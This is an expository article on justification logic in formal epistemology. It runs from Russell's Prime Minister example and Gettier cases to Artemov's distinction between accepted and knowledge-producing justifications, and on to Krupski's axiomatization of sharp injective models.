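# Justification logic and the distinction between accepted and knowledge-producing justifications

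## Knowledge, justified belief and Russell's Prime Minister example

Justification logic is a branch of formal epistemology, which studies knowledge and belief using mathematical logic. Most epistemic logics can express that an agent knows F, but not the reason for F. Justification logic has formulas of the form t:F, read "t is a justification for F", where t names a reason. Between 2017 and 2020, the logician Sergei Artemov extended this language to record which reasons an agent relies on and which reasons are good enough for knowledge. His main test case was Bertrand Russell's Prime Minister example.

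Russell gives this example in chapter 13 of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), titled *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion* in the Standard Ebooks edition, where he asks whether knowledge is simply true belief. Suppose a man believes that the late Prime Minister's surname began with B. He is right, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman (Russell takes Bannerman as the surname). But the man believes it only because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Mr. Balfour. His belief is true, but nobody would call it knowledge.

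Russell argued that the man lacked knowledge because he deduced his belief from a false one. A true belief also fails to be knowledge if it is inferred from true premises by bad reasoning. Someone who knows that all Greeks are men and that Socrates was a man, and infers that Socrates was a Greek, reaches a true conclusion but does not know it. Even valid reasoning from true premises is not enough, because the premises must also be known. The man in the example could draw valid conclusions from the true premise that the Prime Minister's last name began with a B, but he would not know them because he did not know the premise. Russell saw that "validly deduced from known premises" is circular as a definition of knowledge. He settled for saying that knowledge is either intuitive or inferred from intuitive knowledge, and warned that the concept is not precise.

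On the account of knowledge as justified true belief, a person S knows that P exactly when P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The third condition is meant to exclude true beliefs that are only lucky guesses, such as a confident and correct call of tails made on no evidence. Textbooks call this the traditional analysis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), it is a convenient fiction that philosophers ever widely accepted it, and those who stated it were mostly its critics.

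Edmund Gettier is the best-known critic of the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. In his first case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the job will actually go to Smith himself who, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but he does not know it. Gettier's second case, which uses an "either–or" sentence, has the same structure.

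Russell's example is not quite a Gettier case, because Russell never says what evidence the man had for his belief about Balfour. It would become one if the man had a good reason for his mistake, such as an error in a usually reliable reference book.

Epistemologists also distinguish having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the analysis of knowledge, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it and infers the danger from a black cat crossing the street. Her evidence adequately supports what she believes, so she has "propositional" justification, but she lacks "doxastic" justification because her belief is not based on that evidence. A logic must distinguish the two to handle Russell's example correctly, and the standard logic of knowledge has no way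 to do so.

### Knowledge as truth in all accessible worlds

That standard logic goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator □, so that □F reads "the agent knows F". (Many authors write K for □.)

Possible worlds supply the meaning of □. A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the sentences under discussion are concerned. A model has three parts: a set of worlds, a valuation that fixes which atomic sentences are true at which worlds, and an accessibility relation R. On the most common reading, wRv means that an agent in world w has no information that would tell w apart from v. The rule for knowledge is then:

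□F is true at w exactly when F is true at every world v such that wRv.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the rule with Zoe, who cannot see her yard. She is concerned with two sentences, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", which give four possible worlds. In the actual world there is a hen and no dog. Zoe has sharp ears, and the hen always clucks but the dog never barks, so she can tell whether there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Two worlds are therefore accessible to her, one with only a hen and one with both animals. She knows there is a hen because that is true at both worlds. She does not know there is a dog because that is false at one of them. She also knows that she does not know this, because she lacks that knowledge at both worlds.

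Three principles of this logic matter for what follows. The first is the distribution axiom,

□(F→G)→(□F→□G).

If F→G and F are both true at every accessible world, then so is G, for any accessibility relation R. An agent who knows an implication and its antecedent therefore knows its consequent.

The second is the truth axiom, □F→F, meaning that what an agent knows is true. Unlike the first, it depends on R. It holds if every world is accessible from itself, because the actual world is then among the worlds where F must be true for □F to hold. If some world w is not accessible from itself, the axiom can fail. For example, if F is true everywhere except at w, then □F is true at w although F is false there.

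The third is the rule of necessitation, which permits the step from a proof of F to □F. A theorem is true at all worlds, and so at all accessible ones. The rule applies only to theorems, so it does not justify the formula F→□F, which would make the agent know every truth. That formula fails in the world with both a hen and a dog, where "there is a dog" is true but Zoe does not know it. Even with this restriction, the rule and distribution together imply that the agent knows every logical consequence of what he knows, a problem called logical omniscience.

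Belief has its own accessibility relation and the same kind of clause: the agent believes F when F is true at all the worlds that fit his beliefs. The actual world need not be one of these, so beliefs can be false.

A model with two accessibility relations, one for belief and one for knowledge, easily represents Russell's example of a man whose true belief is not knowledge. Let B stand for "the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B", and take three worlds in which the late Prime Minister was Bannerman (the actual world), Balfour and Gladstone respectively. B is true in the actual world. Only the Balfour world fits the man's beliefs, and B is true there, so he believes B. For knowledge, all three worlds are accessible, and B is false in the Gladstone world, so he does not know B.

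They are right, however, because the Gladstone world was added by hand to give an answer already settled on other grounds. Nothing in the model represents the man's reason. With B as the only atomic sentence, the same three worlds would serve equally well for someone who had drawn the letter from a hat. Of the three conditions in "justified true belief", possible worlds represent belief and the truth axiom guarantees truth. Justification has no counterpart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) points out. If asked how you know that Abraham Lincoln was tall, you would mention books and photographs, and would hardly say that he was tall in every situation compatible with your knowledge. An ordinary answer of this kind claims that there is a reason, whereas the modal clause makes a claim about all worlds.

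### From explicit proofs to reasons

The notation t:F comes from the foundations of mathematics, where the reasons are proofs. For the intuitionist L. E. J. Brouwer, a mathematical statement is true when it has a proof. In 1933 Kurt Gödel took a first step towards making this exact by reading □F as "F is provable". To classical logic he added the necessitation rule and the axioms of distribution, truth and □F→□□F. The result is the modal logic S4, and Gödel translated intuitionistic logic into it by putting □ in front of every part of a formula.

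Gödel himself noted a problem with reading □F as "F is provable in a fixed formal theory T". When F is a contradiction, ⊥, the truth axiom □F→F becomes □⊥→⊥, which amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Necessitation then gives □(□⊥→⊥), which means that T proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic.

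In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, Gödel suggested avoiding this problem by replacing "F is provable" with "t is a proof of F". Whether a particular t is a proof of F can be checked in T. If it is, T proves F; if it is not, T proves that it is not. In both cases T proves "if t is a proof of F, then F", without relying on its own consistency. The lecture was not published until 1995. By then Artemov had rediscovered the idea and axiomatized it as the Logic of Proofs, which became the first justification logic.

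The step from proofs to reasons in general took another decade. In 2005 Artemov and Elena Nogina combined the two notations in one system, linked by the axiom t:F→□F, which means that whatever has an explicit justification is knowable. In the same year Melvin Fitting gave the Logic of Proofs an epistemic semantics based on possible worlds. Artemov's 2008 paper on the logic of justification gave the subject its name and formalized several examples, including Russell's and Gettier's. Because t may now be a newspaper report or a glance out of the window, t:F means only that t is a reason for F. It no longer guarantees that F is true, and it does not by itself mean that anyone believes or knows F.

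To model how an agent treats the available reasons, Artemov (2018) separated accepted justifications from knowledge-producing ones in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, a preprint first posted in March 2017. He called the resulting structures justification epistemic models, or JEMs. By September 2017 he had renamed them justification awareness models, or JAMs, according to a footnote in *On the sharpness and the injective property of basic justification models* (Krupski 2017). "Awareness" alludes to a 1988 device of Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's, which limits what an agent knows to the sentences he is aware of. Artemov applies the limit to reasons instead. His 2018 conference paper and 2020 journal article keep the later name.

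### Two definitions

Artemov finds two justifications for B in Russell's story. The right one, r, is that the late Prime Minister was Bannerman, and the wrong one, w, is that he was Balfour. The man bases his belief on w and ignores r. This reading adds to Russell's story, which mentions no second reason the man could have used. It also makes the man resemble Ingrid, because he has good support available for his belief but bases it on something else.

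A modal description of the case can record that B is true, that the man believes B with a justification, and that he does not know B. Artemov objects that these three facts would be the same if r did not exist.

In a JAM the reasons come first, and belief and knowledge follow from them by definition:

- An agent believes F when some justification that he accepts is a justification for F.
- An agent knows F when some justification for F is both one that he accepts and one that is knowledge-producing.

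Russell's man believes B because he accepts w, which is a justification for B. He does not know B, because knowledge requires a single justification that is both accepted and knowledge-producing. The justification he accepts, w, is not knowledge-producing, and he does not accept r, which is.

Artemov states that his models do not analyse why a justification is knowledge-producing or why an agent accepts it, so whoever builds the model must decide both beforehand. The decision is sometimes easy, as in Artemov's mathematical version of Russell's story, which concerns the equation 16/64 = 1/4. The right justification is to divide the numerator and denominator by 16, while the wrong one, which is shorter and easier, is to strike out the 6 in each. A pupil who relies only on striking out the sixes believes a true equation but does not know it. If she later learns to divide by 16 and relies on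 that as well, she does know it, even if she still trusts the other method, because the definition requires only one good reason among those she accepts.

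## Justification terms and the application operation

Artemov's definitions of belief and knowledge both refer to "some justification", so whether someone believes or knows something under these definitions depends on which justifications there are and how they combine. The pupil who divides by 16 combines at least two. One is her reason to think that dividing the numerator and denominator by the same number leaves a fraction's value unchanged. Another is her reason to think that 16 goes once into 16 and four times into 64. Neither alone supports 16/64 = 1/4. Justification logic represents such a combination by a complex term made up of simpler ones.

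### Terms and formulas

The language has two kinds of expression, terms for reasons and formulas for sentences.

- Every constant a, b, c, … and every variable x, y, z, … is a term. If s and t are terms, so is s·t.
- Every sentence letter P, Q, … is a formula, and so is ⊥. The connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → form new formulas from old ones in the usual way. If t is a term and F is a formula, then t:F is a formula.

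A constant names an unanalysed reason for an axiom, and variables name all other unanalysed reasons. In a general theorem, a variable stands for an arbitrary reason, much as x stands for an arbitrary number in algebra. In a model of a story, it can name one particular reason, as w and r do in Artemov's version of Russell's example.

The colon binds more tightly than the connectives, so x:P→Q means (x:P)→Q. The formula ¬x:P means that x is not a reason for P, while x:¬P means that x is a reason to think P false. Justification assertions can also be nested. If x is a proof of P and y is a referee's report certifying that proof, then y:(x:P). Terms never contain formulas, however, so the term x·y does not show what x and y are reasons for.

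### The logic J⁻

Artemov uses J⁻ as his base logic. It has the axioms of classical propositional logic, the rule of modus ponens (from F→G and F, infer G) and one further axiom, for application:

s:(F→G)→(t:F→[s·t]:G).

The square brackets only group symbols. Suppose that s is a notice that the library closes on public holidays, and t is a calendar that marks today as a public holiday. The notice is a reason to believe "if today is a public holiday, the library is closed". Then s·t, the notice applied to the calendar, is a reason to believe that the library is closed.

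The application axiom has the same form as the distribution axiom □(F→G)→(□F→□G), but with a different term in place of each box. The modal axiom uses the same box for the agent's knowledge of G as for his knowledge of the premises. In the application axiom, G has a longer term than either premise, which shows how G was derived from them.

The order of s and t matters because the first term has to support a conditional and the second has to support its antecedent. Here t·s is of no use because the calendar, t, does not support a conditional whose antecedent is supported by the notice, s. Brackets also matter, since [x·y]·z applies x·y to z, whereas x·[y·z] applies x to y·z.

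A term records an argument. Its constants and variables are the starting points, and each dot marks one use of modus ponens. The term omits the formulas, so it need not have a unique conclusion. If x supports several conditionals and y supports their antecedents, x·y supports all their consequents.

### A worked example

Let A be "the museum is open today" and B be "the museum has a café". A visitor has read A on the museum's website (x) and B in a guidebook (y). To get a reason for A∧B, she also needs a reason c for the logical axiom A→(B→A∧B). The derivation, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some More Technical Matters*, runs as follows.

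1. c:(A→(B→A∧B)). This is the assumption about c.
2. c:(A→(B→A∧B))→(x:A→[c·x]:(B→A∧B)). This is the application axiom with c for s and x for t.
3. x:A→[c·x]:(B→A∧B). Modus ponens, from 1 and 2.
4. [c·x]:(B→A∧B)→(y:B→[[c·x]·y]:(A∧B)). This is the application axiom again, with c·x for s and y for t.
5. x:A→(y:B→[[c·x]·y]:(A∧B)). Propositional logic, from 3 and 4.
6. x:A∧y:B→[[c·x]·y]:(A∧B). Propositional logic, from 5.

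The term [[c·x]·y] records the steps of the argument in order: the logical axiom is applied to the website, and the result is applied to the guidebook. The corresponding modal theorem, □A∧□B→□(A∧B), does not record either source.

When both conjuncts are A and both reasons are x, the same derivation yields [[c·x]·x]:(A∧A). J⁻ does not prove x:A→x:(A∧A), although A and A∧A are logically equivalent, because recognising the equivalence takes a step of reasoning that the term has to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme example of a conjunction that repeats P as many times as there are elementary particles in the universe. In modal logic, anyone who knows P also knows that conjunction. In justification logic, the conjunction needs its own term, and one constructed in this way would be astronomically long. Renne (2013), in *Comments on Artemov*, takes the main lesson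 of justification logic to be that more distant conclusions need larger justifications, so explicit knowledge of them takes more work.

### Why J⁻ needs constants

Line 1 of the derivation is not a theorem of J⁻, because J⁻ proves no formula of the form t:F. We can show this by treating justification assertions as if they were sentence letters and making them all false. The classical axioms are true whatever values their parts have. Every instance of the application axiom is true because its antecedent, s:(F→G), is false. Modus ponens preserves truth, so every theorem of J⁻ is true under this assignment. Since every t:F is false under it, no t:F is a theorem.

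Another assignment makes every t:F true and P false. The application axiom still holds, because [s·t]:G is true, but x:P→P is false, so J⁻ does not guarantee that a justified sentence is true. If instead every t:F is false and P is true, then P→x:P is false, so a true sentence need not have a justification.

The museum example fails in J⁻ for a similar reason. If x:P and y:Q are true for two sentence letters P and Q, and every other justification assertion is false, then the application axiom is again true, because no conditional has a justification. But t:(P∧Q) is false for every term t. A reason for P and a reason for Q do not combine into a reason for P∧Q without a reason for the logical principle connecting them.

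A constant specification supplies reasons for logical principles. It is a list of formulas of the form

cₙ:cₙ₋₁:…:c₁:A,

where A is an axiom of J⁻ and c₁, …, cₙ are constants. If c₂:c₁:A is on the list, c₁:A must be on it too. Adding the formulas on a list CS to J⁻ as further axioms gives the logic J⁻(CS). Four kinds of list are important here.

- The **empty** specification has no entries, which leaves J⁻ as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates it with an absolutely sceptical agent. Such an agent can still draw conditional conclusions of the form "if x:A and y:B, then t:F".
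- In the **total** specification every constant justifies every axiom, including the axioms that the list itself adds.
- A specification is **axiomatically appropriate** if every axiom has at least one constant, again including the axioms that the list adds.
- A specification is **injective** if each constant justifies at most one axiom.

The total specification is axiomatically appropriate but not injective. It also allows a constant to justify an axiom that mentions the constant itself, such as c:((P∧¬[c·x]:P)→P). An axiomatically appropriate specification can be injective if there are enough constants. For Russell's example, Artemov numbers all formulas and lets the constant cₙ justify an axiom exactly when n is that axiom's number. Each instance of A→(B→A∧B) then has its own constant, so the c in the museum example could not also justify the instance for two other sentences.

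The choice of list affects what the logic proves. An ordinary set of axioms and rules determines a single logic, but, as Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026) point out in *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, one set of justification axioms yields many logics, depending on the constant specification. An axiomatically appropriate list treats every logical axiom as justified from the start. This is too strong an assumption for an agent who has never considered most of the axioms, but Artemov accepts the idealization in his models.

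### Internalization

With an axiomatically appropriate list, the logic can represent each of its own proofs by a term. Artemov proved this property, called internalization, for the Logic of Proofs, and the same argument works for J⁻(CS).

**Theorem.** Let CS be axiomatically appropriate. If J⁻(CS) proves F, then there is a ground term p (a term without variables) such that J⁻(CS) proves p:F.

**Proof.** The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation of F. There are three cases.

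- F is an axiom of J⁻. Since CS is axiomatically appropriate, it contains c:F for some constant c. Let p be c.
- F is itself on the list, so it has the form cₙ:…:c₁:A. Since CS is axiomatically appropriate, it also contains c:F for some constant c. Let p be c.
- F comes by modus ponens from G→F and G. Both have shorter derivations, so by the induction hypothesis there are ground terms s and t such that J⁻(CS) proves s:(G→F) and t:G. The application axiom and two uses of modus ponens give [s·t]:F. Let p be s·t, which is ground because s and t are. ∎

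The list needs constants for its own entries because of the second case. If c₁:A were on the list without a constant of its own, the induction would fail at that entry, because there would be no term for the theorem c₁:A.

Fitting (2018) says in *What Are Justification Logics?* that the resulting term internalizes the steps of the proof. A small example is the proof of A→A from two standard classical axiom schemes, F→(G→F) and (F→(G→H))→((F→G)→(F→H)).

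1. d:((A→((A→A)→A))→((A→(A→A))→(A→A))). An instance of the second scheme, with constant d.
2. a:(A→((A→A)→A)). An instance of the first scheme, with constant a.
3. [d·a]:((A→(A→A))→(A→A)). Application, from 1 and 2.
4. b:(A→(A→A)). Another instance of the first scheme, with constant b.
5. [[d·a]·b]:(A→A). Application, from 3 and 4.

Deleting the terms leaves an ordinary proof of A→A. Its three axioms correspond to the three constants, and its two uses of modus ponens correspond to the two dots.

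Internalization is the counterpart of necessitation, which modal logic has to adopt as a rule. J⁻(CS) assumes justifications only for axioms, and the induction extends them to all theorems. The same induction works for reasoning from premises. If F follows from A and B in J⁻(CS), and x:A and y:B, then using x and y as the terms for the premises produces a term t, containing no variables other than x and y, such that t:F. The museum example is one such case.

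### Other operations

Most justification logics have further operations on terms. The sum s+t justifies everything that either s or t justifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares s+t to two volumes of an encyclopedia, which together contain enough evidence for F if either one does. Adding sum to J⁻ gives the logic J. If t justifies F, proof checking, written !, produces a justification !t of the assertion t:F. A referee's report on a proof is an example of !t. If t does not justify F, negative introspection, written ?, produces a justification ?t of ¬t:F. Mathematical proofs have no such operation, since a single proof ?t would have to establish ¬t:F for each of the infinitely many formulas F that t does not prove.

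Artemov's framework needs none of the three. Sum is useful when a single term has to cover alternatives. Let a justify A→A∨B and b justify B→A∨B. If x:A or y:B is true but we don't know which, then [a·x+b·y] justifies A∨B either way. But belief in a JAM only requires that some accepted term support the sentence. An agent who accepts x and y also accepts a·x and b·y, and whichever of these justifies A∨B is enough for belief. Sum would also blur the distinction the framework is meant to draw, because the sum of a reliable reason and a misleading one justifies whatever either of them justifies. The other two operations concern justifications for claims about justifications. Neither definition requires an agent to have these, and a constant specification already provides them for the axioms.

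Renne suggests adding other ways to combine reasons besides application, including default rules of the form "G normally follows from F", and even fallacies such as inferring F from F→G and G, provided that the logic can also recover from error. Russell's Socrates example uses this fallacy. With application alone, a model can represent the bad argument only by an unanalysed variable z such that z:"Socrates was a Greek", which leaves out the two true premises. J⁻ therefore cannot record where a bad argument goes wrong, although it can record how a good one works.

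*Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (Ghilezan and Padhiar, 2026) extends the terms with lambda abstraction, which programming languages use to form a function from an expression. If x:A implies t:B, then λx.t justifies A→B. The terms include no constants, yet every theorem still has a term without free variables. Instead of [[d·a]·b], the term for A→A is λx.x, the function that returns whatever reason it receives.

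This simplification would not work in Artemov's setting. The logic of Ghilezan and Padhiar is intuitionistic and contains proof checking and the factivity axiom t:F→F. Proof checking gives x:A→!x:(x:A), from which abstraction yields λx.!x as a justification for A→x:A. Factivity then makes A→x:A a theorem. Every variable therefore justifies every truth and, by factivity again, nothing else. This is harmless in a logic of proofs, where a variable can stand for a proof of any formula. But in Russell's example, w and r would justify the same sentences, and the difference between thinking of Balfour and thinking of Bannerman would be lost.

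### Giordani's criticism

Giordani (2015), in *A new framework for justification logic*, argues that the standard interpretation of t:F confuses being an admissible reason for F with being a reason that the agent has actually admitted. His target is Fitting's possible-worlds semantics, read as an account of explicit knowledge, in which t:F is true when F is true at all accessible worlds and t is admissible evidence for F. Suppose F is true at all worlds accessible to an agent, and s and t are both admissible evidence for F. Then she must explicitly know F because of t, even if she has never thought of t, and she must also know it because of s. If the logic includes proof checking, she must also explicitly know that she explicitly knows F.

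Giordani illustrates the distinction with a case from Aristotle. A learner knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, but does not realise that a certain figure inscribed in a semicircle is a triangle. A justification for the claim about this figure's angles can be found, and in that sense the learner has potential knowledge of it, but he does not yet have actual knowledge because he has not constructed the justification.

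Giordani therefore uses two notations. He writes [t]F when t is an admissible justification for F, whatever anyone thinks of it, and E(t,F) when the agent admits t as a justification for F. He then defines t:F as [t]F∧E(t,F). The application axiom still holds for an ideal agent. Only a weaker form holds for an ordinary agent, in which t:(F→G) and s:F imply that she can reach [t·s]:G by further steps of inference.

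The criticism is correct if t:F means "the agent knows F for the reason t". It does not apply to J⁻ as Artemov uses it, because there t:F is not a claim about the agent, and a separate set contains the reasons the agent accepts. This removes Giordani's first two consequences, and the third does not arise without proof checking.

A drawback of Giordani's own solution is that admissible justifications support all the logical consequences of whatever they support. In *Logic of Implicit and Explicit Justifiers*, Giordani connects the distinction with two ways of reading a sequence of sentences, as a set of axioms or as a proof constructed from them. A set of axioms already has all its consequences, whatever the order of its members. Similarly, under his 2015 axioms, if [t](F→G) and [s]F, then both t·s and s·t are admissible justifications for G. The order of the terms, and with it the record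 of the argument, matters only for what the agent admits.

Two parts of the criticism do apply to Artemov's models. Giordani's agent accepts a reason for a particular sentence, whereas Artemov's agent accepts a term along with everything it justifies. This difference disappears only if each term justifies at most one formula. Also, because the accepted set is closed under application, Artemov's agent resembles Giordani's ideal agent. A JAM can represent Aristotle's learner before he accepts any reason to think that the figure is a triangle. But once he accepts one, in the model he believes the conclusion about its angles, even if he has never put the two premises together.

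## Interpreting a justification as a set of formulas

Whether one term can justify several formulas depends on what kind of object a justification is. Artemov takes a justification to be the set of formulas that it justifies. He compares this to the way mathematicians treat a predicate as a set. The predicate "is taller than", for example, is the set of pairs whose first member is taller than the second.

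The idea comes from formal proofs. In the simplest proof systems, a proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. Lehmann and Studer explain in *Belief Expansion in Subset Models* that, in the Logic of Proofs, t:F is true when F occurs anywhere in the list t, not only as the last line. If we ignore the order of the lines, a proof becomes a set of formulas.

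### Basic models

A basic model gives every formula a truth value and every term t a set of formulas, written t*. The connectives behave as in classical logic. One clause connects the two parts of the model:

t:F is true exactly when F is in t*.

As before, F itself need not be true.

To specify a basic model, it is enough to choose a truth value for each sentence letter and a set for each term. The choices are so far completely free, and from the point of view of classical logic t:F is just one more sentence letter. The application axiom restricts them. For two sets of formulas S and T, let

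S ▷ T = {G : for some F, F→G is in S and F is in T}.

The set S ▷ T contains every formula that follows by one application of modus ponens from a conditional in S and its antecedent in T. If S is {P→Q, Q→R} and T is {P}, then S ▷ T is {Q}. It does not contain R, because deriving R would take a second application, with Q as a premise. T ▷ S is empty, because T contains no conditional.

**Theorem.** The application axiom holds in a basic model exactly when s* ▷ t* ⊆ (s·t)* for all terms s and t.

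**Proof.** Suppose the inclusion holds and that s:(F→G) and t:F are true. Then F→G is in s* and F is in t*, so G is in s* ▷ t*. By the inclusion, G is in (s·t)* and so [s·t]:G is true. Conversely, suppose the axiom holds and G is in s* ▷ t*. Then there is a formula F such that s:(F→G) and t:F are true. The axiom makes [s·t]:G true, which means that G is in (s·t)* as required. ∎

The models of J⁻ are the basic models that satisfy this closure condition. A model of J⁻(CS) must also make every formula on the list CS true, so if c:A is on the list, A must be in c*. Two truth assignments seen earlier correspond to models of J⁻. Making every t:F false assigns each term the empty set, and making every t:F true assigns each term the set of all formulas.

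J⁻ proves exactly the formulas that are true in all its models. Ordinary propositional logic is enough to show this, although such results usually need a special construction. The only rule of J⁻ is modus ponens, so a proof in J⁻ is a classical proof from instances of the application axiom, with justification assertions treated as sentence letters. Soundness follows. For completeness, suppose that J⁻ does not prove F. By the completeness of classical logic, some truth assignment makes every instance of the application axiom true and F false. Let t* be the set of all formulas X such that this assignment makes t:X true. This gives a basic model in which F is false, and by the theorem it satisfies the closure condition. The same argument works for J⁻(CS), and for J⁻ with any other set of extra premises, even an infinite one.

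The proof is easy because a basic model contains little more than a list of the true justification assertions. It can record that a photograph supports one sentence and not another, but it doesn't explain why.

### Telling equivalent sentences apart

The following basic model shows that J⁻ does not prove x:F→x:(F∧F). Let x* = {F}, and let every other term justify every formula. The closure condition holds because any term of the form s·t is different from x and so justifies every formula. In this model x:F is true, but x:(F∧F) is false because x* contains only F, and F∧F is a different formula. The implication remains unprovable if we add a constant specification, since the constants in this model already justify every formula.

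A basic model interprets a formula as a truth value but a justification term as a set of formulas, taken as they are written. Justification assertions are therefore hyperintensional: they can distinguish logically equivalent sentences. Artemov gives the example of 0 = 0 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Both are proved, so both are true in all possible worlds, and a modal operator that depends only on truth at worlds cannot distinguish them. Justification assertions can, because a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

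Evidence for a sentence can still be turned into evidence for an equivalent one. For example, t may justify A∧B but not B∧A. If the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, internalization gives a ground term p that justifies A∧B→B∧A, so p·t justifies B∧A.

### Sharp models

The closure condition requires s·t to justify certain formulas but doesn't prevent it from justifying others. In a basic model, for example, the library notice applied to the calendar that marks today as a public holiday must justify "the library is closed", but it may also justify "the library owns a Gutenberg Bible", which has nothing to do with the notice or the calendar. Krupski regards such an assertion as nonsense, since [s·t]:G is supposed to mean that G follows by modus ponens from something s justifies and something t justifies.

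A sharp model excludes these extra conclusions by replacing the inclusion with an equation: s* ▷ t* = (s·t)* for all terms s and t. Sharp models are also much easier to specify, because once we choose the truth values of the sentence letters and the sets for the constants and variables, the equation fixes the sets for all compound terms. The equation also matters for knowledge, because it prevents a combination of reliable reasons from supporting a false conclusion that neither reason supports.

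Sharpness by itself makes no difference to which formulas are valid. Artemov states without proof that J⁻ and J⁻(CS) are complete for their sharp models. The idea is clearest for two variables, x and y. Suppose a formula is false in a model where x·y justifies R, although nothing in x* and y* leads to R. Choose a sentence letter G that does not occur in the formula, and add G→R to x* and G to y*. The contents of x* and y* now lead to R, and every assertion in the original formula keeps its truth value.

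An infinite set of premises can prevent this repair. In Artemov's example, 0 is a constant and the premises are ¬0:F for every formula F, so 0 justifies nothing. In a sharp model of these premises, 0·0 also justifies nothing, so ¬[0·0]:P is true. But J⁻ cannot derive ¬[0·0]:P from the premises, because in another basic model 0* is empty and every other term, including 0·0, justifies every formula.

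### Injective models

In an injective model each term justifies at most one formula, so we can recover the formula from the term. Krupski wants this so that we can judge a justification by itself, without asking which sentence someone is using it to support. Suppose a newspaper reports an election result correctly and a football score wrongly. If one term stands for the whole newspaper, we have no good way to say whether that term is good enough for knowledge. An injective model needs a separate term for each report, so we can classify the two reports differently. Injectivity also removes the difference between accepting a reason and accepting it for a particular sentence, which Giordani's criticism depended on.

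A sharp model is injective if each constant and variable justifies at most one formula. Every compound term then also justifies at most one formula, because one conditional and one antecedent yield at most one conclusion. The constant specification must be injective too. The total specification has no injective models, since it makes every constant justify every axiom. Injectivity also conflicts with the sum operation, because if s justifies F and t justifies a different formula G, then s+t justifies both.

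Unlike sharpness, injectivity makes new formulas valid. Let P, Q and R be three different sentence letters, and consider

¬(x:(P→Q) ∧ y:P ∧ [x·y]:R).

Suppose all three conjuncts were true in an injective model. Then x·y would justify Q by the closure condition and R by the third conjunct. Q and R are different formulas, so this contradicts injectivity. The formula is therefore true in every injective model, including every sharp one.

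J⁻ does not prove it. Let x* = {P→Q, P→R} and y* = {P}, let all other constants and variables justify nothing, and use the sharpness equation to calculate the rest. Then x·y justifies both Q and R, so the three conjuncts are true. This model is sharp, so sharpness without injectivity does not make the formula valid.

A different formula needs both properties:

x:(P→Q) ∧ [x·y]:Q → y:P.

In a sharp injective model, if x justifies P→Q and x·y justifies Q, then y justifies P. Sharpness means that x·y can justify Q only if there is some G such that x justifies G→Q and y justifies G. By injectivity, G→Q must be the same formula as P→Q, so G is P. Without sharpness, the claim can fail because x·y might justify Q even if y justifies nothing. It can also fail without injectivity. If x* = {P→Q, R→Q} and y* = {R}, then x·y justifies Q through R, but y does not justify P. In a sharp injective model,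 then, a true assertion about a compound term determines which formulas its parts justify, while the term alone does not.

### Krupski's logic of sharp injective models

In the first version of his preprint, Artemov left open how to axiomatize the sharp injective models. One obstacle is that ¬(x:(P→Q) ∧ y:P ∧ [x·y]:R) is valid only because Q and R are different letters. Logicians normally expect a valid formula to remain valid when other formulas replace its letters. But replacing R with Q here makes the formula false whenever x justifies P→Q and y justifies P.

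Krupski's solution uses two languages. In the language of the model, the letters are fixed sentences. In the language of the logic, they are placeholders, and two placeholders may stand for the same sentence. His logic, J_ref, therefore does not prove the negated conjunction. It proves

x:(P→Q) ∧ y:P ∧ [x·y]:R → (Q↔R).

If all three assertions are true, then Q and R stand for the same formula, so they have the same truth value.

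J_ref also has a reference variable v_t for each term t, which stands for "the formula that t justifies". If t justifies nothing, v_t can stand for any formula. Besides the axioms of J⁻, the logic has three groups of axioms:

- **Unification** expresses injectivity. Suppose that t₁:F₁, …, tₙ:Fₙ are true. Consider all the ways of filling in the placeholders so that whenever two of these terms become identical, the formulas they justify become identical too. If F and G become the same formula in every such case, then F↔G.
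- **Assignment** gives the reference variables their meaning. It has the form t:F→t:v_t, so if t justifies anything, it justifies v_t.
- **Sharpness** reconstructs the premises of a compound term. If s·t justifies v_(s·t), then s justifies v_t→v_(s·t) and t justifies v_t.

Together these axioms prove the formula that needs both properties. Assume x:(P→Q) and [x·y]:Q. By assignment, x·y justifies v_(x·y), and by sharpness, x justifies v_y→v_(x·y) and y justifies v_y. Since x justifies both P→Q and v_y→v_(x·y), these must be the same formula, so their antecedents P and v_y must also be the same. Unification therefore allows the step from y:v_y to y:P.

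Krupski proved that J_ref is sound and complete for sharp injective models, and that it is decidable. His decision procedure tests a formula by trying to build a model in which it is false. It sorts formulas into true and false ones, adds the assertions that application and sharpness require, and then equates formulas that the same term justifies. It repeats these steps until the construction succeeds or reaches a contradiction. The procedure sometimes has to try several alternatives, but there are finitely many and each terminates. The formula is a theorem exactly when every alternative ends in a contradiction.

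The journal version, *On sharp and single-conclusion justification models* (Krupski 2020), adds complete axiomatizations for two larger classes, the injective models and the sharp models. Krupski had already indicated in a closing comment in the preprint that the logic of injective models does not need reference variables and is also decidable. His short note *Exact justification logics* (2020) treats the sharp models separately and extends the result to models in which sum is sharp as well as application. If Artemov is right that J⁻ is complete for its sharp models, axioms for sharpness alone add no new theorems in the language of J⁻. The new theorems in that language come from injectivity, alone or together with sharpness.

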